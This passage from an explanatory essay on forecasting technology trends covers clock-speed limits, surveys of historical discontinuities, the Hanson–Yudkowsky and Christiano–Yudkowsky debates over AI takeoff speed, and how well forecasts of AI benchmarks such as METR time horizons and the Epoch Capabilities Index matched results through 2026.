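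*The real cost of sequencing* explains the long exponential trend as a series of overlapping sigmoids, one for each technique. Packan correctly saw that one of these sigmoids was flattening. The next technique took over partly because chip makers used Moore's law to plan their research, so an approaching limit set off a well-funded search for a substitute. Forecasters cannot count on such a search in industries that don't plan their research around a trend.

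### Clock speed, which did stop

Processor clock speed, the rate at which a chip runs through its steps, rose from 66 megahertz in Intel's first Pentium in 1993 to 3.06 gigahertz in late 2002, doubling about every 21 months. At that pace it would have passed 14,000 gigahertz by early 2024, but Intel's fastest desktop chip at that time reached 6.2 gigahertz.

The growth had depended on a rule that Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM published in 1974. The power a transistor uses is proportional to $CV^2f$, where $C$ is its capacitance (how much charge it stores per volt), $V$ is the voltage and $f$ is the clock speed. If engineers shrink every length and the voltage by a factor of $k$, then $C$ falls by a factor of $k$, $V^2$ falls by a factor of $k^2$, and $f$ can rise by a factor of $k$. Power per transistor therefore falls by a factor of $k^2$, as does the transistor's area, so the chip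 can run faster without producing more heat per square centimetre.

By the early 2000s, engineers could barely lower the voltage, because transistors designed for lower voltages leak more current when they are off. With $V$ fixed, each new generation of transistors uses the same power per transistor in a smaller area. The heat from each square centimetre doubles in a typical generation, where $k$ is about 1.4. Intel had expected the design behind its Pentium 4 to reach 10 gigahertz, but in 2004 it cancelled a 4-gigahertz version and turned to chips with several processor cores.

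In 2001 Pat Gelsinger, a senior Intel executive, warned that if trends continued, chips would produce as much heat per unit of area as a nuclear reactor by 2005. Unlike the failed predictions about transistor counts, his argument directly concerned the measured series, clock speed. A faster clock produces more heat in any silicon transistor, whatever its insulation is made of, and nobody had a cheap way to remove that much heat.

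Extra cores kept transistor counts and total computing power growing, but they speed up only work that programmers can divide among them. The speed of a single program that runs one step after another grew by about 52 percent a year from 1986 to 2003, by 23 percent a year from then until 2011, and by under 4 percent a year after 2015, according to John Hennessy and David Patterson's textbook on computer architecture. A 2004 forecast that computers would keep improving at the old pace was therefore roughly right for a supercomputer centre but badly wrong for programs that could use only one core.

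## Which past cases count: disputes over the comparison class for AI

Anyone who argues from a single famous case can find one to support almost any view of AI. Processor clock speeds, for example, stopped rising while transistor counts kept growing. To get a base rate, a forecaster has to count cases. The research group AI Impacts did this to learn how likely AI is to advance abruptly. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially revised in 2020) covers 38 trends in about 21 areas, from building heights to the temperatures at which materials superconduct.

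### A count of abrupt advances

AI Impacts measures an advance by how many years early it came, given the previous rate of progress. Korzekwa (2020), in *Description vs simulated prediction*, uses suspension bridges as an example. The longest span grew from 176 metres in 1826 to 564 metres in 1929, an average of 3.8 metres a year. Two years later, in 1931, the George Washington Bridge in New York beat the record by more than 500 metres, an increase that would have taken about 130 years at the old pace.

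An advance that comes more than ten years early counts as a *discontinuity*, and one that comes at least 100 years early counts as a large one. The term is wider than "jump" because the old slope need not resume afterwards. The researchers called a discontinuity "robust" if they judged that it lay clearly outside any plausible continuation of the trend.

| | All discontinuities | Large | Robust | Large and robust |
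|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number found | 88 | 39 | 20 | 14 |
| Trends with at least one | 20 | 15 | 16 | 12 |
| Share of the 38 trends | 53% | 39% | 42% | 32% |

Ten events produced all 14 of the large robust discontinuities. They included the first Egyptian pyramid, the first non-stop transatlantic flight, the first intercontinental missile and a ceramic superconductor discovered in 1987. The atomic bomb was the most extreme. Weight for weight, explosives had taken about a thousand years to go from half the power of TNT to twice its power, and the first nuclear weapons had about 4,500 times its power. AI Impacts estimates that this jump equaled roughly 7,000 years of progress.

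The size of a discontinuity depends heavily on the measure and the trend curve used. The Atlantic telegraph of 1858 was 2,085 years ahead of the trend for sending a short message. But it needed 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship was still faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words. The steamship *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, which put it about 400 years ahead of a linear or exponential trend. But naval ships had been growing along a steeper curve, and on that curve it was only 11 to 13 years ahead.

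These percentages overstate how common discontinuities are, because the researchers went looking for them. AI Impacts (2019) collected around ninety suggestions of technologies that might have advanced abruptly, many through questions on Facebook and Quora, and then mostly studied the promising ones. It therefore treats its figures as a loose upper bound for similar trends.

Grace's (2020) survey, *Discontinuous progress in history*, also gives two very different base rates. In the average trend it examined, large robust discontinuities occurred about once in a thousand years, equivalent to a 1 percent chance per decade, but they accounted for 14 percent of total progress. If the question is whether AI will reach a certain level through a discontinuity, 14 percent is arguably the better starting point, since AI progresses far more in a decade than most of these technologies did.

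A large discontinuity appeared in 11 of the 16 trends in what AI Impacts calls "product features", such as the size of ships, but in none of the six trends that tracked how well a product did its main job. A forecaster who thinks of an AI benchmark as a feature will therefore expect more large discontinuities than one who thinks it measures overall performance.

Grace noticed that abrupt advances often came with a new growth rate. Fifteen trends changed pace sharply at some point, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. She tentatively suggests that a discontinuity is a sign of more fast progress to come. Part of this link probably follows from how a discontinuity is defined. The record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 degrees a year before 1987 and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. One year at the new pace equals about 14 years at the old one,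 so a slope change alone would count as a discontinuity.

### A list that nobody chose for its breaks

In *A prior for technological discontinuities*, Nuño Sempere tries to avoid the selection problem by taking 50 technologies from a list that Wikipedia editors had compiled for their own purposes. He read briefly about each and judged whether its progress had been abrupt. He counted 19 discontinuities, 12 of them big, which gives a base rate of 24 percent for big discontinuities. With only 50 cases, sampling error alone puts that rate anywhere from about 14 to 37 percent.

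Sempere's "big" is a looser standard than AI Impacts' "large and robust". A commenter who had worked on the AI Impacts survey compared the two lists and found that AI Impacts had investigated seven of the technologies Sempere considered big and confirmed three. Sempere guesses that about a third of his twelve would pass the stricter test, or 4 in 50, which he rounds to a 10 percent chance over a technology's lifetime. For AI he raises this to 30 percent, mainly because of what he knows about the field, and says he did not do so in a principled way.

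Counting in years also sets a very high bar for a technology that improves quickly. If METR's time horizon doubles every seven months, it would have to rise 145,000-fold at once to be ten years ahead of its trend. Another commenter on Sempere's post imagined a secret trillion-dollar AI project at a time when the largest known projects cost about 100 million dollars. Given how fast AI developers were then increasing their computing power, the project would have been slightly less than four years ahead of the trend, too little for AI Impacts to count.

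AI Impacts found no discontinuity in its two AI trends, chess ratings and image recognition, and the image data covered only a couple of years. These results are weak evidence about the breaks that AI forecasters usually argue over, which would put progress one or two years ahead of schedule.

### Hanson, Yudkowsky and the growth of everything

In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about comparison classes on the blog they shared. Hanson compared advanced AI with the few times the whole human economy had begun to grow faster. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998) fits three exponential growth modes to two million years of estimated world output, and adds the earlier growth of animal brains for comparison.

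| Mode | Doubling time | Began to dominate | Faster than the previous mode by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | 550 million BC | |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | 150 times |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BC | 250 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | about 2020 | 140 times |

In this model, the economy was doubling only about every 15 years because the switch to industry was still under way. If the next mode is faster by a similar factor, world output will double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks.

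Hanson gave a popular version of the forecast in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008), with a doubling time of a week to a month. That range doesn't follow from the other numbers in the article. Dividing its 15-year doubling time by its speed-ups of 60-fold and 250-fold gives three months and three weeks. The published range seems to rely on the earlier model's doubling time of 6.3 years for industry.

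He estimated the date by counting doublings. The economy doubled about nine times under hunting, seven under farming and ten so far under industry, so a new mode might already be overdue. If industry instead lasts for as many doublings as brain growth did, the switch comes around 2075.

Hanson's outside view therefore predicts an enormous trend break. He named as a likely cause machines that can do most human mental work and that factories can copy cheaply. But he doubted that a single machine would race ahead of everyone else. In his view, most innovation consists of many small gains by the people who build and use things, and a big improvement in one part of a complex system usually improves the whole only slightly. Fast-growing sectors also tend to slow down once the rest of the economy limits them. In the 2008 debate, he gave a less than 1 percent chance that one hand-coded AI would suddenly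 go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful, and he took Yudkowsky's estimate to be over 10 percent.

Yudkowsky thought farming and industry were the wrong comparison for AI because neither changed the human brains that did the inventing. Similarly, the animals that natural selection improved did not redesign natural selection. An AI that can rewrite its own design, by contrast, would improve the process that makes the improvements.

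He compared this to a labourer pushing a wheelbarrow at constant speed. If the speed instead grows in proportion to the distance already covered, steady motion turns into exponential growth. More generally, let $I$ be an AI's ability and suppose it improves itself at the rate

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = c\,I^{a}.$$

With $a = 0$, ability rises in a straight line, as it does when someone outside the system improves it at a fixed pace. With $a = 1$, growth is exponential. If $a$ is less than 1, growth keeps slowing in percentage terms. If $a$ is greater than 1, ability approaches infinity in a finite time, though in practice it would reach some physical limit first. Much of the dispute is about the value of $a$, and no historical growth series measures it for a machine that redesigns itself.

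Yudkowsky cited human evolution as evidence for a high value. Natural selection acted on our ancestors with roughly constant force, and each further step in intelligence doesn't seem to have taken exponentially more time. Hanson replied that being able to change one's own design doesn't mean knowing how to change it usefully.

Hanson also tested the theory against history. If changes to the process of invention matter most, the largest accelerations should coincide with them. He found at best two matches among the five most dramatic events in the early fossil record. Writing arrived at about the same time as farming, but few people could write and what they wrote didn't help farmers much. He asked why the next such change should speed up growth if past ones had not. Yudkowsky later argued that population and output are poor measures of how fast a process invents, since a better-designed wolf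 that needs more food can leave the world with fewer wolves. But if he rejects the test for that reason, he also has to give up the theory's historical support.

Hanson's own series, though, has just 54 data points, only two of them from before 10,000 BC, and it contains two or three transitions, depending on whether brains count. A commenter on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* complained that people who compare models of long-run growth, Hanson included, rarely measure systematically how well the models fit. When Yudkowsky asked Hanson how surprised he would be if the pattern failed, Hanson put the probability of failure at between a quarter and a half.

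### When causes change beneath a trend

Yudkowsky argued in *The Weak Inside View* that forecasters should distrust an extrapolation when the causes of the trend change, and that they may then predict which way the trend will shift but not by how much. His example was Moore's law, which human engineers produced. If minds running a million times faster took over the engineering, chips should improve faster. If the law simply continued, those minds would do ten million years of thinking in ten years and improve chips only a hundredfold.

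Commenters on *The Weak Inside View* defended the Moore's law graph. One pointed out that computers already helped to design each new generation of chips, and that this added machine intelligence had only kept the doubling time from getting longer. He also said that firms that planned for faster or slower progress than Moore's law had done badly, while those that trusted the graph had done well.

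Yudkowsky wondered which method had won in past clashes between a trend and an argument about its causes, and couldn't think of a case. The history of computer chips includes several. Pat Gelsinger argued that heat would end the trend in clock speed, and the trend did end. Others argued that transistors would stop shrinking, but transistor counts stayed on trend. These cases partly support Yudkowsky's rule, but they also show how hard it is to apply in advance, since both sets of arguments rested on real physical obstacles.

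### Christiano, Yudkowsky and the olympiad

Yudkowsky had a similar argument in 2021 with Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who expected progress to be continuous but fast. In 2018 Christiano had defined even a "slow takeoff" as one in which world output doubles within four years before it ever doubles within one. He argued that before anyone builds an AI that transforms the economy, someone will build a slightly worse one that is already extremely valuable. As the value grows, more people compete to make the next improvement, so no single developer should find a huge advance that everyone else has overlooked.

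Yudkowsky thought this gave far too much credit to markets, which often fail to invest in a technology until it works. His favourite comparison was between humans and chimpanzees, whose brains have much the same parts and differ in size by a modest factor, yet only humans have gone to the Moon. He argued that even when some technical measure follows a smooth curve, nobody can tell from the curve when an important new ability will appear.

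The commenters on Sempere's post had the same disagreement about GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Some thought it fit the existing trend in perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Others replied that it could still have been a leap in reasoning or coding. Another critic said that researchers can always find some smooth curve afterwards, and asked whether progress in large ships had seemed continuous to the Aztecs. This objection is a fair warning about hindsight, but it changes the question from how fast a quantity grew to how well people had prepared for it.

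Christiano and Yudkowsky struggled to find a bet because their views differed most about events near the arrival of very powerful AI, when a bet would be of little use. They settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest of six hard problems for school students. The question was whether an AI built before one of the contests from 2022 to 2025 could win a gold medal under the contest's time limits. In a public post in February 2022, Christiano recorded his probability as below 8 percent and Yudkowsky's as above 16 percent.

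In July 2025 an experimental OpenAI model and a version of Google DeepMind's Gemini each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 35 points out of 42, the threshold for gold. Yudkowsky's forecast of a gold-level result was better than Christiano's. Christiano had also put the chance of an AI solving the hardest problem below 4 percent, and neither system solved it.

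One such result moves opinion only slightly. If the two probabilities are taken at face value, the gold medal was twice as likely on Yudkowsky's view as on Christiano's, so someone who had trusted the two men equally should now favour Yudkowsky by two to one, or 67 percent. Reaching 95 percent would take five independent results of the same strength. Christiano had said beforehand that a gold medal would earn Yudkowsky one "bit" of credit, the same doubling of the odds, and that it might raise his own probability of a sudden takeoff from 30 to 50 percent.

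The bet was also lopsided as evidence. If no AI had won gold, the odds would have moved toward Christiano by a factor of only 0.92/0.84, or about 1.1. He would have needed nearly eight such results to offset one gold.

It is also unclear whether the medal supports sudden progress in particular. A year earlier, DeepMind's systems had scored 28 points, one short of gold, though they took up to three days on some problems. Going from a near miss to a narrow success in a year looks fairly continuous. Both men had thought gold by 2025 unlikely, so the result is weaker evidence that AI advances in leaps than that it was advancing faster than they expected.

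### Reference class tennis

Yudkowsky calls it "reference class tennis" when each side answers the other's comparison with one of its own. *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter* (2010) gives three classes for self-improving AI. One blogger had grouped it with beliefs in the coming of a new world, which supposedly have a success rate of zero. Hanson grouped it with the rise of farming and industry. Yudkowsky would group it with the origin of life and the arrival of human design, and conclude that anyone who expects things to go on much as before will look far too conservative. We will know which of the three was the right class only after we see what happens.

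He accepts the outside view when the new case resembles the past cases as closely as they resemble one another. Japanese students who expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline finished one day before it, which they said was when they usually finished, so a forecaster should ignore their plans. But he thinks such experiments don't show whether economic history is a better guide to AI than an argument about how AI works.

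Hanson objected in the comments that he had never tried to end the discussion with one projection. He sees inside and outside views as the ends of a continuum. He cares about how well other people have tested the concepts a forecaster uses, and economists had used theirs on many different problems, whereas Yudkowsky had largely invented his own. This is a stronger defence than an appeal to three past transitions, but it shifts the argument from counting cases to choosing a theory.

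The complaint about convenient choices applies to both sides. Yudkowsky's comparison class has two members, which he picked because they were important according to his theory. A commenter on *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* accuses people who play down historical discontinuities of choosing the time window and the measure to fit a story.

Daniel Kokotajlo wanted to drop the phrase "outside view" because people had come to use it for far more than base rates, including deferring to experts, correcting a suspected bias, and dismissing an idea because it sounds like science fiction. He argued that these methods got undue credit from the success of reference classes in psychology experiments and forecasting tournaments. He also objected to forecasters averaging an "inside" and an "outside" estimate with weights chosen by intuition, because he did not think the tournaments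 supported that either.

Defenders of base rates can accept all of this and still distrust detailed stories about causes. They argue that even a poor reference class rules out extreme answers, whereas a persuasive story can support almost any answer. A commenter on *The Weak Inside View* also replies that a forecaster who can already imagine the class failing has drawn it too narrowly. For AI, a wider class would add past technologies that changed their own rate of improvement, including the many that did so only a little.

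Kokotajlo's advice takes almost no effort to follow and prevents some confusion. It would not have ended the dispute between Hanson and Yudkowsky, who both said exactly which cases they were using and still disagreed.

### Weights, fixed classes and bets

One remedy is to use several comparison classes and publish the weight given to each. Luke Muehlhauser's *Model combination and adjustment* (2013) recommends combining models instead of looking for a single correct one. Suppose a forecaster expects AI to reach human level in ten years and wants to estimate the chance that a large robust discontinuity will take it there. Counting by time in AI Impacts' survey gives about 1 percent, and counting by progress gives about 14 percent. A forecaster who puts 80 percent of the weight on time and the rest on progress gets 3.6 percent, and one who reverses the weights gets 11.4 percent. Averaging doesn't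 remove the disagreement, because the weights come from judgment, as Kokotajlo complained. But it shows that the two forecasters differ by about a factor of three because of a choice of unit, which they can then discuss.

Weighting the classes works less well when they predict different kinds of events. Hanson's growth modes, Sempere's technologies and the origin of life aren't three estimates of the same number. A forecaster has to define the event first, with a date and a measure, and then drop any class that provides no evidence about it.

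Another remedy is to fix the class before looking at the outcomes. In the mailing-list thread that Hanson began in 2005, Yudkowsky said that a real outside view is one that someone can look up, because people who have to decide which past cases are relevant will remember those that suit their thesis. Sempere's use of a ready-made list comes closest to this standard, but he still chose the list, and he suggests that a history of computing would also have been reasonable. He also judged every case himself and suspects that his interest in discontinuities made him see too many. Using several judges who don't know the purpose of the count would help reduce this bias. Fixing the class in advance works better for a new set of cases than for farming, industry and the atomic bomb, because people already know that history.

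Bets address another weakness, which is that Yudkowsky's rule gives a direction but no date. When commenters pressed him in 2008, he said he could not produce numbers out of thin air. One of them suggested that he spread a million imaginary tokens over the next hundred years to show when he expected machine intelligence to reach some milestone. In the olympiad forecast, both sides committed to a number and a deadline, which three years of arguing about farming and the origin of life would not have made them do. But bets measure only how well people forecast events they can agree to bet on, and those are mostly small and near-term. Christiano wanted a larger set of bets. To learn much about who is right, the two sides would need dozens of questions on which their probabilities differ by more than a factor of two, but people who disagree about the end of a trend often make nearly the same forecasts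 for the next few years.

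## AI benchmark forecasts checked against results

Benchmarks make it easy to score short-range forecasts of AI. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a way of marking the answers, so a forecaster can predict a score for a given date and soon find out how far off the forecast was. Most benchmarks become too easy within a few years, so for longer series forecasters mostly use METR's time horizon or the Epoch Capabilities Index.

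### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first times people. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, it pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do its tasks as fast as they can. The geometric mean of the successful times becomes the length of the task. (For some tasks METR has no reliable time and uses an expert's estimate.) Each AI model then tries every task six times, and METR fits a curve for the chance of success on a task that takes a person time $t$:

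$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $h$ is the 50 percent time horizon, since the chance of success is one half when $t = h$, and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50 percent horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80 percent horizon of 25 minutes, according to figures posted in *tdko's Shortform* (2025). Those two points imply a $\beta$ of about 0.8, which gives GPT-5 a 94 percent chance of success on a five-minute task and a 26 percent chance on an eight-hour one.

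The horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long a model can keep working. METR times people who start each task without knowing the project, as a freelancer would, so someone who already knew it might finish much faster.

Time horizon estimates for the best models are very uncertain because long tasks are scarce. In late 2025, METR estimated the 50% time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 percent interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes (*Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49*). METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) increased the number of tasks in the suite from 170 to 228, and the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. This lowered the upper end of the interval for Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. In May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with this suite.

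Time horizon estimates also depend on the shape of the curve. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that the standard curve is very sensitive to AI models' performance on very easy tasks. For recent models, reasonable alternative curves lower the 50 percent horizon by up to 35 percent and raise the 80 percent horizon by up to 100 percent.

The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more reliable than their level. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that taking account of people's failed attempts would raise the horizons by 28 to 47 percent, but every variation of the analysis changed the doubling time by less than 10 percent. However, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes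 to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The research organisation Epoch AI builds its index (ECI) from benchmark scores alone, without human times. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the expected score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ as

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

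where $C_m$ is the model's capability (its ECI), $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and $\alpha_b$ is the benchmark's slope. A model scores 50 percent when its capability equals the difficulty. Epoch estimates all three sets of numbers together. A benchmark counts as hard if capable models do badly on it, and a model counts as capable if it does well on hard benchmarks. This sounds circular, but it works if enough models have taken overlapping sets of tests. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which introduced the method, used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Epoch can therefore compare two models that never took the same test.

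The index's scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. According to Epoch AI, a 5-point gain corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon when the index launched.

A benchmark's slope matters a lot for forecasts. WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. As a model's ECI rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 39 to 59 percent on WeirdML and from 25 to 72 percent on ARC-AGI.

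The index treats ability as a single number, although some models are better at code and others at images. Developers can also train for particular benchmarks, which makes their models look more capable than they are.

### The MATH surprise of 2022

In August 2021 the Berkeley computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts on the platform Hypermind for four benchmarks, with $5,000 in prizes for each. The table shows the forecasts for June 2022.

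| Benchmark | What it tests | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice exams | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 | Recognising actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | Recognising images altered to fool the model | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The MATH and MMLU results fell outside the forecasters' 90 percent ranges. Steinhardt also paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record, about $2,500 to forecast the 2026 MATH score. The June 2022 result was already at about the 75th percentile of the group's forecast for 2026, so low prizes don't explain the MATH miss.

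Extrapolating from earlier scores would have done no better on MATH. The benchmark was only a few months old, so there were hardly any scores to extrapolate from. Repeating the best score so far, 6.9 percent, would have missed by 43 points, while the forecasters missed by 38. The forecasters had predicted that progress would accelerate, with scores reaching 52 percent by 2025, and Steinhardt had been surprised at how high that was. Google's Minerva model came within two points of the 2025 forecast three years early.

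Minerva's result came out on the forecasts' target date. A day earlier, the record was still about 7 percent, and the forecast of 12.7 percent would have looked slightly too high.

Steinhardt (2023) scored the next round of forecasts in *AI forecasting two years in*. Extending the previous year's gain would have put MATH at 94 percent by June 2023, but the result was 69.6 percent. Assuming no change would have been 19 points too low. Steinhardt's own forecast beat both, with the result falling at its 41st percentile, and the crowd on the forecasting site Metaculus did about as well. Hypermind's forecasters were again far too low on MMLU. Their median was 72.5 percent, and GPT-4 reached 86.4 percent. Steinhardt pointed out that combining two published methods should already give about 74 percent.

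Steinhardt had published his reasons in advance, so he could check those too. He had named most of the sources of improvement on MATH. But he forgot that new models would train on more data, and that the next model to set the record might be trained less on mathematics than Minerva. These two omissions pushed his forecast in opposite directions, so he was right partly by luck.

### The 2022 tournament

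The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 had 169 participants, a mix of experts and "superforecasters", who are generalists with strong forecasting records. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the forecasts on the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that have resolved. The table shows the probabilities that participants gave to the scores AI models later reached. QuALITY is a benchmark that tests reading comprehension on long texts.

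| Benchmark | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |

Both groups were also far too sceptical about the olympiad gold medal that Christiano and Yudkowsky bet on. Some of the superforecasters' error on MATH came from an outdated starting point. Early in the tournament, their 95th percentile forecast for 2024 was 55 percent, although Minerva had already scored 50 percent. Steinhardt attributes the low forecast to the superforecasters missing Minerva's result. They later raised their forecasts.

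Across all resolved questions, individual participants failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend, or even one that predicted no change. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, but there was no evidence that it beat the trend rule. Many questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities, where simple rules do well, so these results are only weak evidence about forecasts of AI benchmarks.

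The same people were too optimistic about climate technology, so they did not simply underestimate technology in general. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost 4.50 dollars per kilogram in 2024 and experts expected 3.50, but it cost 7.50. Machines removed 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 and 0.60 million.

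### Forecasts for 2025, including some that were too high

By the end of 2024, forecasters had seen AI beat expectations several times. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports how accurately 421 people predicted AI's scores on five benchmarks in 2025. Most were early in their careers, and half expected AI to outdo human workers at every task by 2030. The starting scores below include those of o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI announced in December 2024.

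| Benchmark | Start | Median forecast | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks, human baseline = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

These forecasts were much better than those of 2021. The respondents' 80 percent ranges contained the result 70 to 87 percent of the time, depending on the benchmark. The forecasts for Cybench were too low, partly because some respondents judged the benchmark to be hard and didn't extrapolate from its past scores. The forecasts for SWE-bench Verified were too high. Some respondents had argued that scores rise quickly on the steep part of the S-curve, and expected them to end up near 90 percent.

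The best score on the FrontierMath benchmark was 2 percent until OpenAI's o3 reached about 24 percent. OpenAI measured that score itself, and Epoch's tests later gave o3 at most 18.7 percent. The median forecast was about 30 percent below the eventual result before o3 and about 10 percent above it afterwards, so the news made forecasts more accurate but led forecasters to overcorrect slightly.

The respondents' largest miss was on revenue. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but it was $30.4 billion. Many had assumed that revenue would grow two- to threefold a year, starting from a figure that was already out of date. Revenue grew 4.8-fold, so even tripling the correct starting figure of $6.4 billion would have given a forecast of only $19.2 billion.

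Some people who thought AI progress might speed up sharply in 2025 overshot. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and others published that spring, had SWE-bench Verified reaching 85 percent by the end of August, as a commenter on *tdko's Shortform* pointed out. The best score was about 75 percent at that point and 80.9 percent in December. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) looks back at arguments that much larger training runs might bring an eight-hour time horizon by August. GPT-5's was less than a third as long. Progress did speed up, with the horizon doubling about every 135 days in 2025 compared with a historical 210, but there was no very large jump.

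An Open Philanthropy analysis of an earlier Metaculus tournament also found that forecasters erred in both directions, underestimating benchmark scores but overestimating growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. Anyone correcting for a tendency to underestimate AI should therefore check which quantity the record of past forecasts covers.

### Benchmarks that start near zero

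A new benchmark has no trend to extend, but forecasters can use other benchmarks as the reference class. The table includes LAMBADA, an older language test, and Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath.

| Benchmark | Early score | Later score | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | 7.3% | 49% | within a year |
| MATH | 6.9% | 50.3% | about a year |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40.7% | about a year |
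| Remote Labor Index | 2.5% | 41.3% | 13 months |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | about 5% | 97.6% | 14 months |

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra achieved the Tier 4 result, according to QbitAI (2026) in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* The result is for a revised set of problems, so the two scores are not strictly comparable. The Remote Labor Index, introduced by Mazeika and colleagues (2025) in a paper of that name, measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic (2026) reports 41.3 percent for Fable 5.2 and about 21 percent for the next-best models in its comparison. The release date of one model could therefore determine whether a forecast for November 2026 looks accurate.

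Epoch's formula shows why such rises are not strange. The time horizon doubles every 135 days and each doubling is worth 5 ECI points, so the best models gain about 13.5 points a year. That gain raises a score of 5 percent to 47 percent on a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI, but only to 13 percent on one as shallow as WeirdML. A forecaster who has seen only one low score doesn't know the slope, so the forecast range for the next year should be very wide. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* warns of a related error in its own method, which probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks because hardly any model has yet done well on them.

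These five cases are a biased sample, because people remember the benchmarks on which scores rose quickly. But they do show that a score near zero won't necessarily stay there for years.

### Cotra's forecast for the end of 2026

On 14 January 2026, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra predicted the longest measured AI time horizon at the end of the year. The leading model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, had a time horizon of about five hours. Cotra explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the trend since 2019 implied somewhat less than 20 hours, but she set her median at 24 hours because recent progress might have been faster. Her 20th percentile was 15 hours and her 80th was 40.

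Extrapolating from Opus 4.5's release in November 2025 gives 18 hours at the end of 2026 with a doubling time of 210 days, and 38 hours with the 2025 pace of 135 days. Her compromise of 24 hours gives the faster pace a little over a third of the weight, measured on a logarithmic scale. An equal average of the two growth rates would have given 26 hours.

The benchmark data also supported the faster pace. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, published a month earlier, had found a close link between its capability scores and the time horizon. Its trend of 0.55 units a year corresponds to a 7.6-fold yearly rise in the horizon. Extrapolating at that rate from GPT-5's horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes gives 39 hours at the end of 2026, or 23 to 73 hours across the trend's 95 percent interval.

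In February METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours. Steady growth toward Cotra's median would have put the best model at about 6.4 hours by then. But METR's 95 percent interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so this estimate alone was not enough to show that her forecast was wrong. Cotra had other evidence too. Opus 4.6 had succeeded at least once on 14 of the suite's 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, and AI agents had written a working browser and a compiler. In March she called her forecast much too conservative and guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could still measure it.

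In November, METR published new measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, could complete tasks that take a person about a working week. If that means 40 hours, the result had reached Cotra's 80th percentile with six weeks left in the forecast period. Her January median was too low by a factor of at least 1.7, and the slow trend by at least 2.2. Extending the 2025 pace would have been more accurate than either. METR had added longer tasks since January, so the old and new figures are only roughly comparable.

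Cotra adjusted in the right direction but not far enough, and her March revision may prove too large. To reach 100 hours by the end of December, the horizon would have to rise another 2.5-fold in six weeks, unless models METR had not yet measured were already well ahead of GPT-6 Astra.

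## A speed-up and a plateau read from the same AI data

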